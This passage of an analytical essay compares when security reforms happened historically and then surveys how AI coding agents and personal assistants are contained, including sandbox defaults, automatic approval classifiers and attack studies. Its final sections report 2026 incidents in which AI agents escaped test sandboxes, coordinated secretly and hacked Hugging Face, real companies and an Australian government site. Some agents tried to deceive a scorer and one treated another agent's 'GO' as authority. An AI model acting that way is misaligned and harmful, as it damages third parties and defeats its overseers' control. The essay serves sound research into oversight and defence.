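| Pipeline directives, 2021 | Serious incident | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| **Stalled** | | | | | | | | |
| A sandbox for ActiveX, 1997 | Demonstration | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
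| DNSSEC, from 2008 | Demonstration | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Data protection law after Equifax, 2017 | Serious incident | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Telephone security after Salt Typhoon, 2024 | Serious incident | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the 11 early or late reforms waited for a disaster.

### Which conditions matter

The timing of reform follows "own loss" more closely than any other condition. The Air Force stood to lose its own secrets, and faulty dates in a company's software would have stopped its own billing. In all four stalled cases, the people who could have acted had little to lose. Microsoft would not have paid for the loss if an ActiveX program had emptied a customer's bank account, and telephone companies lost little when spies listened to politicians' calls. The late reforms mostly fall in between. Microsoft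 overhauled its engineering once the worms gave customers a reason to leave, because it then stood to lose business from the harm to them.

Five of the six early reforms began with proof that nobody could seriously dispute, compared with one of the five late ones. But convincing proof was not enough on its own, since Microsoft added no sandbox after the ActiveX demonstration and most domain owners never signed their records after Kaminsky's attack.

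Having a ready and affordable fix distinguishes reform from failure better than it distinguishes early reform from late reform. Half of the early reforms and three of the five late ones had such a fix, but none of the stalled ones did. This fits Kingdon's view that a crisis mostly leads to measures that somebody has already worked out.

Four of the five late reforms also depended on only a few actors, so that advantage alone did not make reform early. It mattered more in combination with a deadline. The Y2K repairs and quantum-safe encryption both needed work from thousands of organisations, and both had deadlines, although nobody knows when a code-breaking quantum computer will arrive. DNSSEC also needed thousands of organisations to act but had no deadline, and it stalled. The Pentagon's programme started early with neither a deadline nor a small number of actors, and few buyers outside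 the government wanted the result.

Earlier harm is more common among the late and stalled reforms than among the early ones, probably mainly because of when the cases occurred. After 1988, almost anyone who made network software could look back on a damaging worm or virus, so nearly every later case counts as having earlier harm. Apple and Google learned from the history of Windows, but other companies knew the same history and waited.

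The pipeline directives are the hardest case to explain. The Transportation Security Administration already had the power to act and relatively few operators to regulate, but it issued them only after Colonial Pipeline shut down. The agency would not have borne the losses from a shutdown, and operators would have objected to binding rules, so it had more to lose by acting than the ratings reflect.

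### Comparing similar cases

Some cases are similar enough to compare directly, which gives better evidence than tallying all the cases. Kaminsky's discovery of a DNS flaw strengthened the argument for two repairs. A few suppliers released the random-port patch within months, while DNSSEC, which depended on millions of people, stalled. Both repairs had the same proof behind them, so the proof cannot explain why only one of them happened quickly.

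The iPhone and the Mac are another such pair, since Apple used similar technology on both but could require isolation only on the iPhone. So are Java and ActiveX, which both exposed users to the same danger.

In the Apple case, and probably in Microsoft's, the timing of reform depended on how many programs and developers the company would lose through isolation. In the DNS case, it depended on how many people had to act and what each would gain. The amount of harm that had already occurred does not explain the difference in any of these cases.

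### How far to trust the pattern

Cases usually become famous because they caused harm, so counting famous cases exaggerates how often reform comes late. Suppose people fix 50 software dangers early and 50 only after harm. If historians remember 20% of the early repairs and 90% of the late ones, the record will contain 10 early repairs and 45 late ones. Someone counting them would conclude that 82% of reforms follow harm, although the true figure is 50%.

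Early repairs can easily go unnoticed. If Kaminsky had not found the fast attack, few people outside the field would have known that Daniel J. Bernstein's early use of random ports had prevented anything. Successful prevention can also look like waste, as the Y2K repairs did after 1 January 2000. The early reforms that people remember tend to be very expensive or unusually dramatic, so they may be a poor guide to ordinary prevention.

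The selection of cases can distort which conditions seem to matter, as well as the count. If a deadline makes a repair more memorable, deadlines will seem more important than they are. The cases also leave out dangers that nobody addressed and that never caused harm, some of which may have met every condition for early reform.

Hindsight may bias these ratings, because anyone who rates the cases knows how they ended. Nobody had proposed CERT in its eventual form before the worm, but it looks like a ready fix because DARPA set it up in six weeks. DNSSEC is rated "no" for own loss, although a bank does lose something when a forger robs its customers. Changing that rating to "partly" would weaken the clearest pattern in the table. There are also only 15 cases, which influenced each other, while seven conditions with three possible ratings each can combine in 2,187 ways. Some condition would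 probably seem to fit even if none of them mattered.

The idea that people reform earlier when the losses fall on them is still more credible than a pattern found only by searching a table. Anderson explained in 2001, before most of these cases occurred, why people neglect risks that fall on others, and the British and American banks he described fit the same pattern. The evidence that deadlines lead to early reform is much weaker because it rests mainly on Y2K.

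### Evidence from ordinary hospitals

Studies that don't select organisations for their fame avoid part of the selection problem. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compared protection that American healthcare organisations bought before a breach with protection they bought in response to one, using a sample of 2,386 organisations from 2005 to 2009. Healthcare suited the study because the law required organisations to disclose breaches and detailed data on their security spending existed.

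Kwon and Johnson found that organisations that bought protection before a breach had fewer breaches than those that bought it after one. They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the breach rate, and adjusted for size and type because larger organisations and teaching hospitals had more breaches. Johnson concluded in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* that early spending was also more cost-effective.

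Kwon and Johnson's main analysis counted the security measures each organisation had. As a check, they also estimated what those measures cost. Three-year prices ranged from about $24 per user for encryption to about $355 for intrusion detection. Each extra unit of early spending was associated with a breach rate about 4% lower, while spending after a breach had no detectable effect.

Where legal requirements applied, the reduction from an extra unit of early spending shrank from about 4% to about 1%. *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a Temple University course's summary of the study, suggests that these organisations may have been trying to satisfy the rules instead of analysing the threats they faced. But among organisations that spent little, those subject to the requirements had far fewer breaches, so the study is not an argument against regulation.

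Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied a larger group of more than 5,000 hospitals, which had 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. They argued that the benefit of security spending depends on whether a hospital changes how it works or adopts the technology mostly for appearances. The same doubt applied to the US government's software attestations.

Neither study was an experiment, and well-run hospitals may both buy protection early and avoid breaches for other reasons, such as better staff. Kwon and Johnson included a statistical correction for this, but such corrections rarely remove the whole problem. The studies tested whether early protection works and don't explain why some hospitals buy it. Their results are evidence against the more optimistic models of reacting, in which a defender loses little by waiting to see where attackers strike. Waiting may work less well than those models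 predict because a single hospital suffers too few breaches to learn much from them.

Kwon and Johnson found larger benefits when they looked at whole states instead of single organisations. This suggests that one hospital's protection also helps others, the kind of externality Varian described. A hospital that considers only its own losses will therefore buy too little protection, even if early spending pays for itself.

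### What makes reform follow a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) studied when a crisis leads to lasting international rules. Their report for the London policy institute Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, compared the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the Covid-19 pandemic.

The financial crisis produced the most reform, including new international rules on how much capital banks must hold. Wilkinson and colleagues identified four reasons: all the major economies suffered similar harm, capable institutions already existed, experts agreed on the cause, and central banks and finance ministries had the authority to act quickly.

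The WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It encrypted files at over a third of England's National Health Service trusts and cost the health service £92 million. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. After the attack, the British government centralised its response to such incidents, while little changed internationally. This fits the idea that governments are more likely to act when the loss is their own, since the British government was responsible for the affected hospitals. But Britain had set up its National Cyber Security Centre before the attack, so part of the reform came early.

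Covid-19 did far more harm, with estimates of excess deaths ranging from 19 to 36 million. Yet Wilkinson and colleagues found that it led to few lasting international arrangements for dealing with similar threats. Governments disputed where the virus came from, put their own populations first and had given the World Health Organization little enforcement power.

Two nuclear accidents allow a closer comparison. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments had agreed two binding conventions, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and one on providing help afterwards. Fallout had crossed borders, its source was clear, and the International Atomic Energy Agency could bring Cold War rivals together and draft the texts. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating but led only to a non-binding plan. The size of an accident therefore does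 not determine the international response either.

Existing institutions and agreement about the cause closely resemble the table's "coordinator" and "proof". But Wilkinson and colleagues chose only crises, so their cases can show what helps reform after a crisis but not that reform needs one. They also mention a possible exception. The United States led the drafting of an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, years before governments were ready to accept it. Governments adopted it in Kigali in 2016 without a sudden disaster to prompt them.

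That amendment belongs to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Scientists warned in 1974 that common industrial chemicals could destroy ozone, and industry resisted regulation for a decade. In 1985 researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and governments signed the treaty two years later. By then the United Nations had a forum for the negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had substitutes to sell. The hole was damage to the atmosphere but not a disaster for people. Like Kaminsky's DNS attack, its discovery persuaded a fairly small group of companies and officials who already had a way to act.

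### Whether people recognise a warning

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, doubts that an AI accident would have this effect. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) criticised other campaigners for a "fantasy of easy, free support", in which a small disaster convinces everyone that the campaigners were right. She thinks an event works as a warning only for people who already understand what it would mean.

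Elmore imagines an AI system that runs equipment in intensive care units and decides that costs and suffering would be lower if the patients died. Each hospital reports its deaths separately, and one blames a power cut while another blames a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest or settled on another explanation. Elmore expects that some would start debating end-of-life care instead, and that the next such event would worry people less because they had heard of something similar before.

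Her example of a successful warning is ChatGPT, which had harmed nobody. She had studied arguments about whether machines could learn language, so seeing a computer hold a conversation changed her expectations at once. She left her job and founded PauseAI US within months.

The essayist Gwern makes the related point that calling an event a "warning shot" is an interpretation of it. The same event can look like a warning to one person and a small, already patched bug to another. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments support this, since people often felt safer after reading about a near miss.

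*Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that people must be able to learn from an accident. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to find out what had gone wrong and change the design. Developers often don't understand an AI model well enough to explain its behaviour. This is less of an obstacle for containment, because engineers can close the hole through which an agent left a sandbox without knowing why it looked for a way out.

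Elmore's argument is strongest for reforms that need broad public support. Responding to the Morris worm and the DNS flaw required only a small group of experts, who were ready. Colonial Pipeline is a partial counterexample, because drivers queuing for petrol could tell something was wrong without understanding computer security, but by then officials had already drafted most of Biden's order.

Some people in the AI industry think only a disaster will make governments regulate AI. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell recalled the head of an AI company telling him that he did not expect governments to step in before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that such a disaster was the best case. Russell told NDTV that the executive saw it as the best case because it would get governments to regulate.

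Wilkinson and colleagues make a more careful version of this argument. The United States and China both want an advantage in AI, companies know far more than regulators, and international bodies can't enforce much. In those conditions, they argue, a crisis may be the only thing that makes inaction untenable. They don't want a crisis, but they recommend preparing for one by drafting agreements and giving public AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies. Elmore also wants people to prepare now, but by persuading the public.

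Their argument is about binding agreements between rival governments, which are much harder to achieve than a change to one company's product. Apple, for example, could sandbox iPhone apps without any other country's consent. An AI treaty could therefore require a crisis even if better engineering does not.

Companies can also want rules before a disaster. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. But governments can be slow even after a crisis has persuaded them to act, as the unfinished US rule on reporting cyber incidents shows.

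## How AI agents are contained today

A company can contain its own agents without a law or treaty, and by late 2026 the makers of several popular coding agents had built in some containment. The products differ in how much of it is on by default.

### The layers

Anthropic isolates its agents in several ways. When Claude runs code for the ordinary chat app, it works in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine on the user's computer and can access only the folders the user has chosen. Claude Code works directly on a programmer's machine, where an optional sandbox limits the commands it runs. Anthropic chose a stronger barrier for Cowork than for Claude Code because office workers can't be expected to judge whether a command is safe.

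Network limits control where an agent can send what it has read. Developers usually block every address except those on a short list, but the list can permit more than it seems to. An outside researcher showed that a hijacked Cowork agent could send a user's files to a stranger through one of Anthropic's own approved addresses. Anthropic closed the gap and now assumes that approving an address lets the agent use every function at that address.

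Restricted credentials limit what a hijacked agent can steal. Deno Sandbox, for example, gives a program a placeholder instead of a secret key (Willison, 2026). A separate program outside the sandbox inserts the real key when a request goes to an approved address. A hijacked agent could still misuse the key at that address, but couldn't copy it.

These three layers are containment in the strict sense. Most products add two others that depend on judgement. Approval prompts pause the agent before a risky step until a person, or increasingly another AI model, approves it. Monitoring records what the agent did, so that someone can notice a problem or investigate it later. Isolation can interfere with monitoring. Companies' security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so administrators have to collect its logs afterwards instead of watching it live.

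### What is on by default

The makers' own documentation shows how three coding agents start on a programmer's computer.

| | Claude Code (October–November 2026) | Codex (June 2026) | Cursor (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | Off | On | On for commands that can run inside it |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | The project and temporary folders | The project and temporary folders | The project and temporary folders |
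| Network access in the sandbox | Blocked until someone approves an address | Blocked | Blocked except for a built-in list of sites |
| Who reviews riskier actions | An AI classifier | The user | An AI classifier |

Even when a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, it covers only shell commands, which are typed instructions that run other programs. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. According to Anthropic, the sandbox does not work directly on Windows, and if it can't start, Claude Code normally runs the commands without it. Anthropic also says the sandbox alone is not enough for an agent working unattended. It tells users who switch off approval to put the whole agent inside a container (a walled-off environment for running software), a virtual machine or a similar barrier.

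Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts with tighter limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex's sandbox has no network access unless the user grants it, and that web searches normally return stored copies of pages instead of live ones. The cloud version installs the software a task needs with access to the network and any secret keys. It then deletes the keys and, by default, disconnects from the network before the agent starts work. OpenAI requires its own staff to use the sandbox.

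Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, lets sandboxed commands contact dozens of sites that programmers often use, including GitHub. Cursor's *Run Modes* says the agent can also read files anywhere on the computer by default, although since October users have been able to limit it to the project's files.

All three products let the agent ask to run a command outside the sandbox if the command doesn't work inside it. Programmers need such exceptions, but the sandbox's protection then depends on whoever approves them to reject harmful commands.

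### From human approval to automatic approval

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier that year. They were more critical of Claude's plans for whole tasks, rejecting 39% of them. This suggests that people can supervise an agent when it asks them something worth thinking about, but not when it interrupts them dozens of times a day.

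Many Claude Code users also turn the questions off. A quarter of interactive sessions began with almost all checks disabled, and 62% of users had either worked this way or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. These figures come from Anthropic's records of its own product and don't include how many people had turned on the sandbox.

Anthropic tested human approval by hiring 1,053 people for a coding study and replacing one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. "Auto mode", in which an AI classifier reviews actions instead, blocked 89% of the same commands. The participants were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so programmers might be more careful with their own code. But the gap between the participants and the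 classifier is large, and the participants' low refusal rate is consistent with the high approval rate in ordinary use.

On 14 August Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individuals and small teams, and it has since extended the default to every plan. Cursor introduced a similar system in May, a week after it stopped offering new users the option to approve every action.

An AI reviewer can work better than a tired human and still let some dangerous commands through. If an agent attempted ten dangerous commands and the classifier had an independent 89% chance of stopping each one, at least one would get through about 69% of the time. A determined attacker can also look for commands the classifier misses. In July, a firm hired by Anthropic made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But in late August, Rehberger published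 an attack on auto mode that he said worked about 80% of the time. In a few of his tests, the classifier let a malicious program start and then stopped Claude from shutting it down. Willison agreed with him that anyone who might attract an attacker should run agents in a sandbox.

### Agents compared with operating systems

Operating systems limit every program from outside because any program may be faulty or hostile. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents. It compares the AI model to an untrusted user, the model's tools to the requests that programs make to the operating system, and the software running the agent to the kernel, which should check each request. In most of today's open-source agents, the model, its tools and the checks on them all run with the same permissions. Some of the rules are only written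 instructions to the model, and later text can override them.

Pirch and colleagues tested four open-source personal assistants. These agents run on the user's own computer, connect to email, calendars and other accounts, and gain new abilities from "skills" that strangers write. OpenClaw is the original and by far the most popular. IronClaw is a version designed for security, Nanobot is a deliberately small one, and NemoClaw, from the chip company Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. The researchers tried 16 attacks, some of which did not apply to every agent. They tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if it worked at least once.

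| Purpose of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse the agent's tools | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Reach the data of other users or skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Reach protected files, settings or passwords | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Contact people or sites without permission | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
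| Alter logs or evade a security check | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| **All attacks** | **16 of 16** | **7 of 12** | **7 of 15** | **11 of 16** |

Sandboxing blocked most attacks on protected files, settings and passwords. These attacks succeeded every time against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, but in only two of 15 cases against the other three. The researchers had to switch on Nanobot's sandbox themselves. NemoClaw's sandbox mostly protected the computer from the agent, but it did not stop one user's conversations from leaking to another, because both users shared the same sandbox.

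None of the four agents kept one tool's data separate from another's. An operating system gives each program its own memory, but these agents put every tool's output into the single stream of text that the model reads. A weather report from a malicious skill can therefore influence what the agent does with the user's email.

The tests used an open-weight model, which anyone can download. When Pirch and colleagues repeated attacks on IronClaw with models from Google and OpenAI, most also worked. The results don't apply directly to coding agents such as Codex, which Pirch and colleagues excluded because their makers control them more tightly. But the results show that four agents with the same purpose had each adopted a different subset of protections that operating systems have used for decades.

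### Problems without a known answer

Engineers already know how to build a sandbox, filter network traffic, hide a password and keep a log that a program can't alter. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, three American universities and elsewhere, concentrates on the harder parts. It examines 11 real attacks on agents, including ChatGPT, Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot, and recommends three main remedies. Each would have helped the agent that collects invoices from email, but none is ready to use in full.

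Developers try to separate instructions from data, so that an agent obeys its owner and treats an invoice only as something to read. Processors make a similar distinction by marking parts of memory as either data or instructions. Language models have no marking as reliable as this, and attackers have repeatedly defeated attempts to train them to respect labels in the text. Banning agents from following any instructions in documents would also make them much less useful, since a programmer may want an agent to read a manual and do what it says. Agents therefore need a rule for deciding which new instructions to accept, but nobody has a reliable one.

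Least-privilege policies are harder to write and verify for AI agents than for phone apps. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent's task changes with every request. The owner might say "collect the invoices, but don't share anything sensitive", and software would have to turn that sentence into exact rules about files and addresses. Because "sensitive" has no exact definition, the rules may be wrong even if a computer enforces them perfectly. Another AI model could write the rules, but then someone has to check them.

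**Control of information flow.** An agent may need to read a bank statement without being allowed to send it to a supplier. The system could label the statement as private and block any message that contains information from it. But once a model has read the statement along with 40 emails, nobody can tell which of them influenced its next sentence. To be safe, the system has to assume that all of them did, so every output soon carries every label and the agent can't send anything. All 11 attacks involved a failure to control information flow.

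Some designs avoid part of the problem by limiting what the model decides. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes CaMeL, which turns the owner's request into a small program before the agent reads anything from outside. A separate interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and blocks steps that break the rules. An email can't add a step to the program, but the agent is also less able to change its plan when it learns something new.

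### What containment costs

A sandbox can save a programmer time. When Anthropic added one to Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84%, because the agent could run most commands inside it without asking. This gives companies a commercial reason to build sandboxes, as Willison predicted in January.

Sandboxes cause problems when the agent needs something outside them. One Cursor user complained in *Allow list disappears unless you choose sandbox* that "so many things fail there which wastes time", and asked for a way to skip the sandbox while keeping a list of approved actions. Anthropic had a similar problem with Cowork. It first ran the entire agent inside a virtual machine, but if the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't even help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the part that plans and talks to the user out of the machine, leaving only code execution inside.

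Automatic review also lets agents work longer without interruption. Anthropic found that business customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, although teams that adopt new tools early may have been more productive anyway. A company therefore has a financial reason to replace human approval whether or not it also adds a sandbox.

The conflict is harder to avoid for personal assistants. Willison calls the most dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. The Frontier Model Forum mentions a proposal that no agent should have all three. The invoice agent can work without the third, but an assistant that answers its owner's mail needs them all. The Forum suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders or sending it only to approved recipients, which would rule out answering a new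 customer. Granting each permission for one task and then withdrawing it would reduce the danger, but it works poorly for recurring tasks such as updating a calendar from the inbox every morning.

### How well the Windows 95 comparison fits

Second Thoughts' comparison of agents to Windows 95 fits OpenClaw well. OpenClaw has access to its owner's files and accounts. Marketplaces offer more than a million skills for agents of its kind, and the security service VirusTotal found hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026. Researchers have recorded more than 100 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw since its release in November 2025. If its developers introduced strict permissions now, many existing skills would probably stop working, as programs would have on Windows 95.

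Coding agents are easier to contain. They run on operating systems that already provide isolation, which Windows 95 did not. A coding agent can also do most of its work in one project folder with access to a few websites, so a sandbox takes away little that its users need. In this respect it is more like a web page in Chrome than a Windows 95 program. Codex and Cursor turn sandboxes on by default, which suggests that the obstacle for Claude Code is not mainly technical.

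But a sandbox protects only what is outside it. An agent that misreads an invoice can still pay the wrong supplier if its owner has let it make payments. As people give agents access to more of their work, more of what people value will be inside the sandbox, where an agent can damage it.

### Software that looks for another way

An ordinary program that can't open a file usually reports an error and stops. An agent is supposed to work around obstacles, and it may treat a security limit as one of them. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" leave a sandbox to complete a task. In another case inside the company, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public website, but auto mode stopped it.

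The same persistence can be useful. In August Willison asked Claude Fable 5 to test a type of virtual machine, but the cloud environment it was working in could not run one. The agent ran the tests on GitHub's servers and planned to remove the temporary set-up afterwards. Willison called the solution creative, though a company that had meant to keep the work inside the first environment might have seen it as an escape from that environment.

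Windows viruses also got around defences, but a person had to invent each new trick. An agent can try many approaches within a single task, even when there is no attacker and the agent isn't trying to do harm. It may therefore soon find a gap that non-malicious programs would never have found.

Since the 1960s, designers of secure systems have assumed that programs may be hostile, so their methods still apply to agents. In Anthropic's products, isolation software that had faced skilled attackers for years proved dependable, while a network filter the company had written itself failed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives a similar explanation of the OpenAI agents' escape in July through a shared service that could reach the Internet on their behalf. These cases are encouraging about the methods, but less so about ordinary products that use them, such as the off-the-shelf virtual machines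 that Schneier's tester distrusted.

Containment also has an advantage over training a model or classifier to behave better. If engineers remove a permission and enforce the new rule correctly, everything the old rules prohibited stays prohibited. A classifier can get worse at one thing while improving at another. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode before and after Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

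## What the agent incidents of 2026 changed

AI companies test how well a new model can hack before they release it, and during these tests they turn off many of the protections that customers get. Containment is then the main safeguard. In 2026 it failed during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and agents broke into the systems of real organisations. Another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending. Nobody died and the known losses were small, so the companies' responses show how far developers will reform without a disaster.

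### What OpenAI's staff saw before July

OpenAI's research agents work in sandboxes, many of which had no direct internet connection in the spring of 2026. The agents could still install software through an internal package service, which had a connection. In a later technical report, OpenAI reconstructed how agents misused this service. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and began to reply, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. By 26 May, agents were also using the service to reach the internet.

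An internal team noticed an agent doing both of these things in late May. But in early July, the leaders responsible for handling security incidents still did not know about the improvised message board or understand why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the package service while attempting ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, perhaps because an agent that attacks systems during a hacking test can seem to be doing its job. Stopping would have given staff two weeks to investigate before the intrusion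 into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

Late on 4 July, the agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed. Responders then found clear signs that someone had taken it over. They shut it down, cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service with tighter rules and reported the flaw to its maker. This was a patch in the sense used earlier, because it closed the route the agents had taken but left the sandboxes connected to a service that could reach the internet. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and just after midnight agents were on the internet again.

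### Three days inside Hugging Face

By the evening of 8 July, agents had set up a new message board. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research investigated what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

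Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and keys, and copied four private collections of source code. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5% of the activity.

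The agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they had read a published description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for a way to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing.

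Impossible tasks seem to have started the trouble. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An agent that had no legitimate way to solve its task, and a large budget for trying, had little left to do but look for a way to cheat.

Some agents refused to take part. One hesitated, having recognised that nobody had authorised it to harm real systems, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as permission. This resembles prompt injection without an attacker, since the agent obeyed another agent's message as if it came from someone in charge. The worm that Matthew Green described would spread in the same way.

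Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about a separate attack, in which agents took full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, and OpenAI announced the link on 21 July.

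Outsiders wanted to know more about the incident, which OpenAI called "unprecedented", and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI published its 37-page report on 26 August, the same day as METR's 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

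### Protections that OpenAI had but did not use

These tests lacked several protections that OpenAI's customers get: filters that block dangerous hacking tasks, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that can review risky actions. OpenAI left them out to measure everything the models could do. It also left out chain-of-thought monitoring, which it used on most of its internal coding agents. This method checks the reasoning a model writes as it works for signs of misbehaviour.

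OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the model was over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when it ran with the instructions and software that normally surround it in ChatGPT.

Both figures somewhat overstate how effective the protections are. OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, and nobody outside the company has checked the estimate. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. Staff received one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach rather than one day, and the run continued. The decision that day probably mattered more than the missing monitors.

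METR could not settle these questions. Its two investigators and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July. They could not run the model that did most of the damage, and their remit did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR wrote that the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. On the forum LessWrong, some readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* argued that an inquiry on these terms should not be called independent. Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back to see more data.

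### Break-ins at other companies' expense

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day and found three incidents the next. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. All three incidents took place in tests built by Irregular, an AI security firm, where a set-up mistake had left an internet connection open, so Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

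In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious Python package described earlier. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything.

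In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs that the first search, which covered 141,006 test runs, had overlooked. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model, but by September it had concluded that the models were also reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model usually acknowledged that harm was possible but carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

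Google's case was similar, but the public heard about it from journalists. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported in September that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. Irregular had run this test too, according to *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (TechSpot, 2026), and *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) again attributed the break-ins to a mistake in the testing partner's set-up. One supplier's errors therefore affected two competing developers, much as a flaw in OpenSSL or Log4j affected many companies at once.

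In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, not taking a hacking test. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one government agency, it broke into a website run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The website publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

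Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct the delay in disclosing the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, two weeks before the company published its report on Hugging Face. OpenAI told the Australian authorities on 10 September by emailing an inbox for public tips. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email arrived. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reported that the incident might also have affected three other government systems.

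| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | 30 July | Anthropic |
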